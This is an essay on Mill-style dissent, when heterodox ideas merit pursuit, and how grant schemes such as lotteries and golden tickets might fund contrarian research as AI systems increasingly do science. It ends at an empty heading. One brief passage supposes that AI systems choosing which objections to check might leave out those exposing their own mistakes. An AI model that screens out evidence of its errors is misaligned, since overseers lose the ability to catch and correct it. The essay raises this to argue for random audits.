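*On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, gives several reasons to tolerate dissent. One is that the dissenter may be right, and another is that she may be partly right. Both are less persuasive if AI systems are nearly always correct. But Mill also argued that when nobody challenges a true opinion, people hold it as a "dead dogma". They forget the reasons for it, and may eventually remember the words but little of their meaning.

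If the receptor explanation is true, a doctor who has only memorised it might prescribe the gut drug to a patient already taking a medicine that blocks the receptor, and the drug wouldn't work. A doctor who had followed the argument about the mice would have thought about what should happen when the receptor is missing. So a mistaken objection could have helped her understand a correct explanation better.

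However, an AI system could warn the first doctor about the other medicine. If doctors routinely consulted such a system, patients would lose little, and the loss Mill described would mainly be in the doctors' understanding. Whether that matters depends on what people want from knowledge, and Mill thought it mattered a great deal.

Mill thought some truths need no opponents. He gave mathematics as an example because all the arguments there are on one side, which fits the way a proof checker can end a dispute. He thought the natural sciences do need opponents, because the same facts can always have another explanation, and he thought people should know why the alternative fails. He expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved, and he welcomed this, but he wanted teachers to replace the lost debate with something like the questioning in Plato's dialogues.

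Artificial dissenters could provide that substitute. Mill wrote that if an important truth has no opponents, people should imagine some and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could find. He also thought students should hear arguments from people who believe them, because teachers tend to present the other side feebly. An AI system that could defend a false theory as well as its best human supporter would remove much of that worry. So Mill's argument is a strong reason to keep debating but only a weak reason to insist on human dissenters.

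### Understanding and self-government

Heidari and Mohseni give a reason specific to people. They argue that one indispensable aim of science is lasting, shared human understanding of the world, in the service of human ends. This understanding includes being able to explain, challenge and, if necessary, reject a claim, and to keep the relevant skills without depending on one AI system. No single person needs to understand everything, but people must collectively hold the understanding and pass it on.

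They turn this aim into a two-part test for delegating research to AI:

- **Human understanding:** a community should delegate a task only if its members can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so.
- **Human direction:** accountable people should continue to decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. The public and its institutions have authority over the goals and uses of research, and researchers have authority over the scientific process.

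The test allows AI to propose hypotheses, check results and replicate studies, but a named human reviewer should assess a paper's central argument, and criticism after publication should remain human. Heidari and Mohseni disclose that the test's wording originated in suggestions from Claude. That seems consistent with their view, since they can explain and defend the test themselves.

One objection is that if science slowed down so that people could understand it, patients would die waiting for cures that AI could have found years earlier. Heidari and Mohseni answer that their test determines what counts as understood, not which treatments doctors may use. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete explanation of how it works, and they still use lithium without one. A treatment that passed its trials could reach patients with the label "verified but not yet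 understood" while researchers prioritized explaining it. Heidari and Mohseni add that a society that doesn't understand a treatment is less able to foresee and correct its harms.

This answer works well for the gut drug, which patients can take while laboratories argue about the receptor, but less well for the search that produces a treatment. Heidari and Mohseni also want researchers to choose their own methods and understand them first. If that lengthened a search from one year to three, patients would wait two more years. For such cases, they would let researchers skip this understanding if the stakes are exceptional, the affected public or its representatives decide democratically, the researchers disclose that they skipped it, and explaining the results later gets priority. They admit that a cost remains, because money spent explaining a treatment that works can't be spent finding another.

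Another objection is that scientists already depend on experts whose work they can't follow. Heidari and Mohseni, like Koskinen, reply that others can question a human expert and hold her responsible, but there may be nobody to ask about an AI system's result. They accept that a reliable system may be enough for knowledge, but they think science also aims at understanding.

Someone who values science only for its cures could reject that aim. But Heidari and Mohseni also make a practical argument that should concern them. An AI system's record of accuracy comes from questions people have already settled, and it may not carry over to new ones. Confirming that it does requires a check that doesn't rely entirely on the same systems. Dissenters help provide that check by demanding tests that the systems' users would not have thought necessary. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this argument would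 be weaker if people could reliably confirm that AI was both accurate and pursuing human aims.

Their argument about self-government would still apply. They compare setting research priorities to holding an election. Even if an AI system could predict the result perfectly, its prediction would not give the winner any authority, because that comes from citizens deliberating and voting. Some scientific disagreements are more like elections than disputes of fact. Suppose everyone accepts that the receptor explanation has a 95% chance of being right. A company may consider that enough to replace the gut drug with a new one that acts only on the receptor, while patients who depend on the old drug may think a 5% chance of losing their treatment is too high. A more accurate estimate would not show that the patients were wrong to object.

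### When objections become noise

The strongest case against human dissent is the time it takes to check. Suppose AI systems make 1,000 claims and ten are wrong. Human reviewers object to half of the wrong claims and one in ten of the right ones, so they raise 104 objections, of which five are correct. If each objection takes a week to check, finding one error takes about 21 weeks. If the systems improve until only one claim in 1,000 is wrong and the reviewers' skill stays the same, finding one error takes about 200 weeks, which makes listening to the reviewers much harder to justify.

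Attempts to pick out the good objections have had little success. Shi and colleagues calculated that someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet would be right 78.0% of the time. Across 260 combinations of people, models and confidence measures, the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better of the two sources. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gained only 0.4 percentage points by adding human judgments to an AI's. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, and the AI's confidence did not indicate which ones.

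People may also be stubborn when they should change their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that when people disagreed with an AI that was right, they accepted its advice only 34% of the time. A better method was to collect the person's and the AI's judgments separately and have a second person decide when the two differed. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right. This made decisions more accurate overall, but when the AI was wrong, the method did about 17 percentage points worse than people working without AI. A community could therefore raise its average accuracy while becoming worse at catching the errors that dissent is supposed to catch.

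Artificial dissenters might be cheaper than human ones, since a funder can run thousands of them, but it is hard to make a model err differently on request. Byun and Wilder tried several instructions, such as telling GPT-5 to look for factors that other forecasters had missed. Only one of 12 combinations of instructions and tasks produced errors negatively correlated with people's. In that case, which involved the social science experiments, the contrarian instruction made GPT-5 less accurate, but combining its forecasts with people's reduced their error by about 6%. The experiment compared the model with people, not with other models, so it is only indirect evidence about whether one AI can usefully challenge five others. Artificial dissenters also produce more objections to check, and in medicine checking one may take another year of work with mice.

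These difficulties justify giving less weight to a scientist who merely believes that the AI systems are wrong. They apply less to a laboratory with a new measurement, because the measurement can be informative even if the laboratory's judgment is poor. They don't apply at all to patients who object to the level of risk. The work a check takes also has to be weighed against the harm a mistake could do. Two hundred weeks of work may be too much for a minor claim about a rare mineral, but it would be worth it to find a hidden danger in a drug that a million people take.

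Nobody knows how much more skilled than humans AI must be before most human objections on factual questions are noise, and the answer probably differs between fields. A field could find out by checking a random sample of objections each year, including some that its AI systems had dismissed. If all 300 objections in a sample turned out to be wrong, the true share of good objections would probably be below 1%. The sample has to be random because AI systems that chose which objections to check might leave out the ones that exposed their mistakes.

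## When is an idea worth pursuing even if nobody should accept it yet?

Even if fewer than 1% of the objections to an AI consensus turn out to be right, a field may have good reason to test some of them. The philosopher Larry Laudan explained why in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) by distinguishing between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means relying on it, for example to decide whether a drug is safe enough to give to volunteers, whereas pursuing it only means working on it. In *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, Fischer quotes Laudan's remark that scientists often pursue theories that are "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals".

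An experiment usually involves pursuing one idea while accepting others. The laboratory with the mice is pursuing the idea that the gut drug has a second target, but it has to accept that its mice lack the receptor.

Pursuing an idea takes much weaker evidence than accepting it. Duerr and Fischer (2025, *Rationally warranted promise*) point out that scientists can reasonably choose what to work on by analogy or rule of thumb, although these would be poor grounds for accepting a theory. The philosopher Nyrup argues that even a theory's power to explain something is mainly a reason to pursue it. A second target would explain why the mice recovered, so it is worth looking for, but other explanations might fit equally well.

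### Defending a theory without believing it

In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher imagines an entomologist named Ellie who studies a brightly coloured moth. Her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic, and she thinks they are probably right. But hardly anyone is testing a newer idea, that the moths use the colours to signal to one another, so she works on that. She defends it in her papers and sticks with it through objections, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

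Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude "endorsement". It is irrational to believe a claim you think is probably false, but you can endorse it if you don't know it is false and your commitment is good for inquiry. For example, being easy to test does not make a theory more likely to be true, but it is a good reason to work on it.

Endorsement offers another solution to Kitcher's problem of getting somebody to choose the worse method. Kitcher relied on ambition, but Fleisher's researcher wants to add as much as she can to the community's chance of success. In Kitcher's example, if 19 chemists are already using X-rays, the twentieth would add 0.9 percentage points to that chance by joining them but 2.9 points by building models alone.

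One difficulty is that Ellie sometimes asserts in print what she doesn't believe. Colleagues who know her field may allow for this, but an AI system that learns from her papers might mistake her advocacy for confidence. She could avoid this by stating how likely she thinks the theory is. Another difficulty is deciding what counts as known to be false. If a community treated whatever the five leading AI systems rejected as known to be false, nobody could endorse a second target for the gut drug, and researchers could pursue only ideas close to acceptance.

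### Why the criteria conflict

Laudan's rule was to pursue the research tradition that has been solving problems fastest. Philosophers including von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, have criticised this rule. Duerr and Fischer give the example of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which stagnated between about 1925 and 1955 and then revived. It progressed slowly in those decades partly because few physicists were working on it. An AI system that assigned agents according to recent progress could make such neglect worse, because a slow-moving idea would get fewer agents and then progress even more slowly.

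Duerr and Fischer prefer to weigh the costs and benefits of pursuing an idea, an approach they take from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Long before AI, Peirce complained that hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood" while testing each one is expensive. The benefits include the prospect of explaining more, connecting separate findings or making new predictions. The costs are time, money and mental effort. Duerr and Fischer provide no formula and expect competent people to disagree, but they require consistency. Someone who thinks continental drift deserved attention because it connected fossils, coastlines and traces of ice should also give a theory she dislikes credit for making similar connections.

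These considerations often conflict. Questions that are easy to test may not matter much, and the most significant ones may take decades to test. An idea that contradicts established knowledge is less likely to be right, but would change more if it were. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer point out that there may be no best choice when rival theories do better on different criteria. An AI system that gives every proposal a single score has to weigh the criteria, even if nobody chose the weights.

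Šešelja and colleagues also argue that whether an idea is worth pursuing depends on who would pursue it and what their goals are. A company that wants to sell a more selective version of the gut drug needs to know about a second target, but a hospital that only wants its patients to recover may not. A funder might also do better with two slightly less promising projects if the most promising one would use up the whole budget.

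### What a 2% chance is worth

Suppose a safe project has a 90% chance of adding 1,000 years of healthy life, and a heterodox project has a 2% chance of adding 100,000. The expected gain is 900 years from the safe project and 2,000 from the heterodox one. If they cost the same, the heterodox project is worth more than twice as much, even though it will almost certainly fail and nobody should believe the idea behind it. It has the higher expected gain per dollar until it costs about 2.2 times as much as the safe project.

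This calculation leaves out several things, including the uncertainty in its own numbers. The 100 is a guess, usually made by someone who likes the idea. If the true gain is 40, the heterodox project is worth only 0.8. The 2% is also a guess, and few people can tell a 2% chance from a 0.5% chance.

Choosing the proposals with the highest estimates makes this problem worse. Suppose that 100 heterodox proposals are each worth 0.8, but a funder's estimates are wrong by a factor of up to three in either direction. The highest-ranked proposals will appear to be worth about 2.4, so the funder will choose them over the safe project, even though none of them is better.

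Suppose a funder supports 50 heterodox projects, each with a 2% chance of making a discovery worth 100 units. If the projects succeed or fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and the expected gain is 100, compared with 45 for 50 safe projects. But if they all depend on the same doubtful idea and would lead to the same discovery, there is a 98% chance that they all fail, and the expected gain is only 2. Fifty proposals written by copies of one AI model might be closer to the second case, so a funder should find out which assumptions they share before treating them as independent.

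**Information from failure.** The calculation also assumes that a failed project is worth nothing. Its failure may teach little, since people already thought the idea was 98% likely to be wrong. But a well-designed experiment can be useful whatever the result. Duerr and Fischer cite the search for the Higgs boson, which physicists expected to be informative whether or not they found the particle. A study that measured everything the gut drug binds to would help chemists even if it found no second target. A badly designed test does harm if people take its failure as evidence against the idea, as they did when Palmer's stain showed no bacteria.

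Researchers can also run a pilot study before deciding whether to pay for a whole project. Suppose 2% of heterodox ideas are correct, and a pilot costs a tenth as much as the full project, never stops a correct idea and stops nine in ten wrong ones. The average cost per idea falls to about 22% of the full cost, so the budget for one full project can test more than four ideas. An idea that passes the pilot still has only a 17% chance of being right, which is enough to justify the full study but far too little to accept the idea.

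### How AI systems choose hypotheses

The best way to choose among ideas is to test them all, which AI systems can do in some kinds of computing and mathematics. Ding and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and ranks them by how well they perform on tests. A strange-looking program can rank highly if it works, so this method leaves room for heterodox ideas.

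When tests are slow or expensive, developers often ask a language model to judge the ideas instead. But in the evaluation of ChemCrow, a chemistry system from 2023, GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish correct results from flawed ones when it acted as its own evaluator. Newer models are probably better at this, but a model that can recognise correct results may still be poor at judging which uncertain ideas deserve a test.

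Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose hypotheses, ranks its hypotheses in a tournament. A model compares them in pairs, sometimes after a simulated debate, and the winners gain rating points, as in chess. Google checked the ratings on difficult science questions with known answers and reported that higher-rated answers were more often correct. This is evidence that the ratings reflect accuracy, but it doesn't show that higher-rated ideas are more worth testing when the answer is unknown.

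A tournament also records which hypothesis wins a comparison but not by how much. If the judge mainly considers which of two ideas is more likely to be right, the safe project will beat the heterodox one whether the latter's gain is 100 or 10,000. Asking the judge to pick the more valuable idea would help only if the judge could estimate each idea's value.

Some systems also score novelty, often by measuring how much an idea differs from earlier papers. Only 38% of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined reported any method for checking novelty. Another paper on Bao, Wu and colleagues' survey of preprint authors, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), found that widely used novelty measures agreed only weakly with experts, and that AI judges strongly favoured AI-written hypotheses when judging novelty. It also reported that a small model trained on the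 scientists' preferences outperformed leading models by up to 27%. But those scientists preferred familiar hypotheses, so a laboratory that used such a model to choose projects might reproduce that preference.

When a system uses plausibility rankings to decide which ideas get tested, it in effect holds them to the standard for acceptance, though nobody applies that standard openly. Suppose an AI judge has read thousands of papers that assume a gut drug works through one receptor. It gives the idea of a second target a low score, so nobody looks for one. No new evidence appears, and the next judge gives the idea the same low score.

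A better procedure would be to estimate separately how likely the idea is to be right, what people would gain if it were, and what a test would cost and reveal. The estimates would still be guesses, but people could see when an idea had been rejected for its low probability and could challenge the other estimates.

### The Station experiments

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) reports experiments on Station, a simulated research community. Each run had six AI agents, three from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The agents chose their own topics, ran experiments, exchanged messages and published papers for one another to read. A run lasted 300 rounds, called ticks, without human help or internet access.

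Du and Chung worried that agents without a clear measure of success would drift towards easy questions. They added two mechanisms to counter this:

- **Supervisor:** One agent stopped doing research and required the others to commit to a research direction for at least 60 ticks. It could not suggest directions, and it had instructions to reject almost every early request to change.
- **Meta Reflection:** Every 50 ticks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 temporarily replaced the agent's own model and reviewed its work from the viewpoint of a human expert.

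Each review used one of 11 prompts, chosen at random. One prompt instructed the agent to identify the assumptions everyone in Station was relying on without question, and to challenge at least one with an experiment. Another was meant to give the agent a distinctive research taste that it would keep after a failed experiment, and cited Hinton's years of work on neural networks.

Du and Chung then gave the agents the research questions from three recent AI papers but not the findings. One paper asked whether an AI system that plays a box-pushing game plans its moves in advance. They divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts and counted how many of them the agents found and supported with evidence:

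| System | Average share of findings recovered |
|---|---|
| Station | 62.7% |
| AI Scientist-v2, with three different models | 14.4% to 20.6% |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 15.4% |

AI Scientist-v2 follows a set research pipeline, and in Codex Multiagent-v2 one lead agent delegates work to others. GPT-5.5 graded the results. An author of the box-pushing paper, who did not know which system had written each report, agreed with it on 64 of 66 grades.

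The two mechanisms explain only part of Station's advantage. When Du and Chung removed both on the box-pushing task, recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, still well above the other systems' best of 19.2%. Unlike the other systems, Station also combined models from three companies, so the comparison cannot show which of its features mattered most.

It also cannot show that prompting agents to question shared assumptions helps. Du and Chung never removed that prompt on its own, and by chance it would have come up in only about eight of the 92 reviews they analysed on this task. After 72% of the 92 reviews, the agent ran experiments that deepened or validated its existing direction. GPT-5.5 carried out every review, so all six agents could have missed the same assumption.

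The agents could not earn points for unorthodox ideas in the main test either, because they scored only by finding what the original researchers had found. Du and Chung therefore asked one of the box-pushing paper's authors to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper. The author gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5 and said they focused too much on minor details. This suggests that freedom to choose a topic does not by itself produce good alternatives, although one person might also give a good unorthodox idea a low rating.

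Agents did better on an open question about how a preference passes between models through unrelated data, as in the owl experiment. A preference for cats failed to pass when the retrained part of the model had a large capacity. The agents restored the transfer by retraining only the model's early layers, which raised the share of answers naming cats from about 4% to 30%. Du and Chung confirmed the effect with four other animals.

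The agents also found that the preference passed best at a medium capacity, and other researchers independently reported the same pattern. Later work found that it disappeared with better-chosen training settings and enough data. The pattern was worth pursuing when the agents found it, but anyone who accepted it as a general rule would have been wrong.

The 60-tick rule resembles part of Fleisher's account, in which researchers who endorse a theory come to value it more and so don't drop it at the first setback. Both could prevent a good idea from being abandoned after bad luck, but they could also waste effort on a bad one. Du and Chung did not report trying other commitment periods, so it is unclear whether 60 ticks is too long or too short.

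### How much to explore, and who decides

Bandit algorithms give more precise rules for when to keep testing an option that looks worse. Computer scientists have developed several ways to avoid the problem in Zollman's model, where a few unlucky results can lead scientists to stop testing a good treatment.

The simplest way to keep exploring is to spend a fixed share of trials, perhaps 5%, on options chosen at random. Another way, called Thompson sampling, is to choose each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. With this method, Ruth, whose confidence in the new treatment fell to 0.23, would have kept using it for about 23% of her patients instead of stopping.

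A third rule, the upper confidence bound, gives a larger bonus to options that people have rarely tried. A common version adds √(2 ln N / n) to an option's average success, where N is the total number of trials and n is the number for that option. Suppose a standard method has worked in 60 of 100 trials and a neglected method in 1 of 4. Their scores are about 0.90 and 1.77, so the rule chooses the neglected method. Its bonus shrinks as it is tried more. If it keeps succeeding only a quarter of the time, the rule returns to the standard method after the neglected one has had about 22 trials in all.

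These rules suit AI agents, which have no career to lose by working on an unlikely idea. But the rules assume that each trial gives a fairly quick and reliable result, whereas a heterodox theory may take years to produce any. They also apply only to options that somebody has listed. If no AI system proposes a second target for the gut drug, exploring the existing proposals will not find one.

The right amount of exploration also depends on how long the community will benefit from what it learns. Suppose testing a neglected method produces seven fewer successes than using the standard method would, and there is a 2% chance of discovering that the neglected method is ten percentage points better. The expected gain is 0.002 successes per future use, so the test is worthwhile only if people will use the method at least 3,500 times. It might therefore be reasonable for a national health service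 to fund the test and for a company preparing its next product to skip it.

This is a reason not to let AI companies set the rate for a whole field, particularly if many laboratories use the same few systems. Each laboratory also has an incentive to let others explore, because it can read their results without paying for their failures. Public funders have longer horizons and can afford more failed projects, but a single funder's rate could be wrong too. It would be safer for several funders to set different rates and publish them.

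They would also need to check that the rates were accurate. A research system's operators could report what share of its agents' time and computing power went to hypotheses the system rated less than 10% likely. If the operators claimed 5% went to exploration but the real figure was 0.1%, critics would have a specific complaint.

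## How could contrarian research be funded?

A funder that reserves money for unlikely ideas still has to choose among them. Most funders ask panels of experts to score applications. These scores are unreliable, and there is some evidence that they are biased against the most novel applications.

### How panels treat unusual proposals

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large public funder of medical research, in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. Their 43 reviewers disagreed about which of 25 real applications were good and about what score a given number of strengths and weaknesses deserved. An application's result seemed to depend more on who read it than on the research it proposed.

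Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement between reviewers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Individual reviewers scored 0.08. After discussion, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. A panel could therefore finish its meeting confident that it had found the best applications when another panel would have picked different ones.

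These results may exaggerate the problem. As Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains, NIH had eventually funded every application in the experiment, so the reviewers were comparing only good applications. But agreement was also low in a later experiment with 412 scientists, which included applications that NIH had turned down. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) found moderate reliability in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, between 0.50 and 0.65, where the usual threshold for good reliability is 0.75. Only about 3% of the disagreement came from reviewers who were consistently harsh or lenient, so training individual reviewers would probably not help much. Hesselberg and colleagues add that some disagreement is healthy, because reviewers who always agree may be too alike to notice what the others miss.

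A noisy panel will sometimes fund a heterodox idea by accident, so a consistent penalty on such ideas would be worse for contrarians than noise. To look for such a penalty, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, helped run a grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers, who did not know the applicants' names. They treated a proposal as novel if it combined keywords that earlier medical papers had not combined. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth scored lower than otherwise similar proposals by similar authors.

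The evidence for this penalty is weaker than people sometimes suggest. It rests on 689 of the 2,130 reviews, because the researchers had the necessary information only about applicants from the host university. Before they adjusted for the topic and the applicant's record, the penalty was about a tenth as large and could have been due to chance. They also acknowledge that very novel ideas may actually be worse on average.

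The reviewers also rated proposals closest to their own expertise about one point worse, on a ten-point scale, than the most distant ones. This could matter more to the laboratory with the mice than the novelty penalty does. A proposal to look for the gut drug's second target would combine familiar keywords, so it would not count as novel on this measure, but its reviewers would probably be specialists in the drug.

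### Drawing lots

A partial lottery screens funding applications for quality and then draws winners at random from those that pass. New Zealand's Health Research Council started one in 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which are worth NZ$150,000 each. Reviewers remove the weak applications but do not rank the rest. The council explained in the NZ Herald that highly innovative applications had kept missing its threshold because reviewers considered them too risky or unconventional.

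Other funders use lotteries more narrowly. In 2017 the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, added a draw to "Experiment!", its programme for risky ideas in science and engineering. A jury chose its favourites, then the foundation drew an equal number of further winners from all the applications the jury thought fundable. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses a draw to break ties. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a statistical method that ranks proposals from the reviewers' votes and estimates how uncertain each rank is. If a proposal's rank is too uncertain to place it above or below the funding line, it goes into the draw. Since 2022 the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has drawn the winners of its £10,000 small grants from all the applications that meet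 a quality threshold.

Most applications fail before the draw in some of these schemes and reach it in others:

| Scheme | Applications | Reached the draw |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, Explorer Grants, 2013–2019 | 394 | 86 (22%) |
| Volkswagen Foundation, first draw, 2017 | 594 | 85 (14%) |
| SNSF, part of its project funding, March 2021 | 278 | 9 (3%) |
| British Academy, small grants, latest round reported in 2025 | over 1,100 | about 60% |

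In New Zealand, the panel turned down 308 applications and 86 went into the draw. Of those, 56 won and 30 lost, and in two of the seven years every application in the draw won. The panel was therefore a much bigger obstacle to a contrarian than the draw. The Swiss draw helps a contrarian even less, since a panel that dislikes an idea will usually place it well below the funding line. SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* describes the nine affected proposals as a small share.

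The best evidence on who applies comes from the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), which reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. People of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of winners. Their share of winners grew almost entirely because their share of applicants did, since their chances relative to other applicants hardly changed. This fits an analysis of earlier rounds, reported in Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky dip for research funding*, which found that drawing lots among the same applicants would not have changed the mix of winners.

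The rise in applications could have had another cause, such as ChatGPT, which appeared in the same year. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change ...*, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships that kept ordinary review, which should account for general trends. They still attributed about 500 extra applicants a year to the switch. They hope a broader pool of applicants will bring more diverse ideas, but they counted applicants, and nobody seems to have checked whether the ideas became less orthodox.

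In the Volkswagen scheme, 60% of both the jury-selected and the randomly drawn projects led to publications, according to Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that patents and later careers were also similar, and that small fields did better under the draw than they had before. But the jury's favourites were also entered in the draw, making up about a fifth of entries in the first one, which made the two groups more alike. Publication counts are also weak evidence of whether one project in 50 will overturn a consensus, and the programme funded only 183 projects in all, including those from before the draw was introduced.

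New Zealand's draw allowed a cleaner comparison, because only luck separated the winners from the losers who had passed the same panel. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues followed 88 of these researchers for an average of 3.8 years in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. Philip Clarke, one of the team, said the results were inconclusive on whether the money had increased their output. The study was too small to show much more, but a larger funder could repeat it.

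### Do lotteries reward weak applications?

Critics of grant lotteries say that funders should choose the best science and that random selection is arbitrary. It does lower the average quality of winners if reviewers can tell which applications are best. The main counterargument is that finding the best ones takes a great deal of research time.

Gross and Bergstrom (2019) modelled grants as a contest in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*. Researchers know how valuable their own ideas are, but the funder sees only their applications. Good ideas are easier to write up well, so strong applications tend to come from good ideas. But if there are few grants, researchers with good ideas have to outdo one another's applications, which takes time they could have spent on research.

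In their main example, the best possible idea is worth 1 and the least valuable ideas, which are the most common, are worth 0.25. If reviewers judge perfectly and 15% of researchers get grants, the model's formulas give an average winning project worth 0.81, but researchers waste 0.63 worth of research on applications for each grant, leaving a gain of 0.18. If the top 45% instead enter a draw for the same number of grants, the average winning project is worth only 0.66. But applicants put in less work because a successful application only gets them into the draw, so the waste falls to 0.38 and the gain rises to 0.28.

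Gross and Bergstrom chose these values for illustration, and real reviewers make mistakes. These mistakes already discourage researchers from polishing applications endlessly, so the advantage of a draw would be smaller in practice. A funder could also give better applications a higher chance in the draw, and the results would fall between those of a contest and a simple lottery.

The case for funding lotteries is about efficiency rather than support for unorthodox ideas. A lottery helps contrarians only if reviewers let their proposals into the draw, so the screening criteria matter more than the lottery itself. Reviewers could screen for sound methods without judging how likely an idea is to be right, which would set a different standard for pursuing an idea than for accepting it. The simulations in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*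 offer some support for this approach. Lotteries among rigorous proposals reduced false discoveries, especially when journals also published more negative results. In real panels, however, reviewers who find an idea implausible may also find fault with its methods.

One way to prevent this is to hold the draw before the reviewers see anything. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes how a German foundation that funds new ideas in university teaching did so in 2023 and 2024. In 2024 the foundation received 6,033 outlines of up to 1,500 characters, drew 500, invited full proposals, and funded 152 of the 461 it received. Luebber and colleagues estimated that the working time spent on applying, reviewing and administration cost €4.2 million, compared with €13.1 million if everyone had gone straight to full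 proposals. The larger figure is hypothetical because it depends on applicants' guesses about whether they would have applied that way.

Unorthodox ideas had the same chance as others in this draw, but reviewers could still reject them afterwards. Almost equal numbers of applicants preferred this system and ordinary review, and only about a quarter thought the draw would produce better projects. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* raises the worry that giving peer review less weight would reduce public trust in research funding. Still, the British Academy's head told Times Higher Education (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025) that rejected applicants accepted a decision more readily when it came from a draw.

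### Reserving money for risk

Funders can also keep a separate budget for risky research. NIH did this in 2004 with its Pioneer Awards, which give a scientist several years of generous support for bold work, and it later added other high-risk research awards. An NIH-commissioned evaluation published in 2012 concluded that the first Pioneer winners' papers had more impact than those of comparable scientists on ordinary NIH grants. But the winners also had more money and freedom, so the comparison doesn't show that the panels had picked riskier ideas.

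Critics often object that panels will spend such budgets on fashionable risks, such as a popular new technique, or on famous applicants whose bold ideas seem safe. All nine of the first Pioneer Awards went to men. In 2019 an NIH advisory group recommended ways to broaden the pool of winners, and NIH then tried reviewing applications for one of its high-risk awards without the applicants' names.

The objection has better support in Europe. The European Research Council says it wants high-risk, high-gain research. Yet Reinhilde Veugelers, Jian Wang and Paula Stephan found in 2022 that early-career applicants who had published highly novel papers were less likely than others to win its grants. Their measure of novelty, like that of Boudreau and colleagues, detects unusual combinations and might miss someone who rejects a standard assumption.

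A funder could require applicants to name the accepted claim they doubt and describe a result that would count against their own view. This would exclude many fashionable projects, which usually don't dispute any accepted claim. Applicants could still qualify by exaggerating a small disagreement. Choosing among the eligible applications by lottery would at least prevent the panel from picking its favourites.

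### Paying people for longer

A funder can choose people instead of projects and let them work without interference. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, employs leading biomedical scientists for renewable terms of several years. It does not require detailed project plans, and it tolerates early failure.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others, mostly on NIH grants, who had won prestigious early-career prizes. After adjusting for differences in the scientists' earlier records, they found that the Howard Hughes investigators produced roughly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1% after appointment as they otherwise would have. The investigators also produced about a third more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work.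 Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues (2026), in *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, summarise such comparisons as showing more novel research and a wider spread of results, as one would expect if scientists were taking more risks.

However, the institute did not choose scientists at random. It tries to pick those about to do their best work, and past records cannot fully show how well it succeeds. It also gave its investigators more money, so the study cannot separate the effect of freedom from that of a larger budget.

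The approach is also expensive, and it helps people who have already succeeded. An appointment now costs roughly $10 million over seven years, which would pay for around a hundred Explorer Grants. If eminent scientists discourage outsiders from entering their fields, as the later research on the deaths of star scientists suggests, making them more secure could reduce dissent. Contrarians may need much less money. The neural-network researchers kept working on university posts and modest grants while their field was unfashionable, so small sums guaranteed for ten years might do more for heterodox research than large ones for a few stars. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

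### One reviewer's enthusiasm

Averaging reviewers' scores puts ideas that most experts dislike and a few love at a disadvantage. In 2017 the Villum Foundation in Denmark began giving each reviewer one "golden ticket", which the reviewer can use to guarantee funding for an application whatever the other reviewers think.

Suppose one qualified reviewer in ten would support a search for the gut drug's second target. If the proposal needs a majority of five reviewers, its chance of being funded is less than 1%. If it needs only one supporter, its chance is 41%, provided that the supporter doesn't use the ticket on another proposal. This works only if the reviewers differ. Five copies of one AI model would tend to support or reject the proposal together, so its chance would fall towards 10%.

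The rule also helps bad ideas that have one admirer. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 successful applications to an American biological institute. Applications with better average scores led to more highly cited work, but those that had divided the reviewers did no better than the rest. This suggests that disagreement should not be treated as a sign of hidden merit. The study is a limited test of golden tickets, however, because only 11% of applications had succeeded, and a proposal that one reviewer loved and nine hated would rarely have been among them.

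### When software writes the applications

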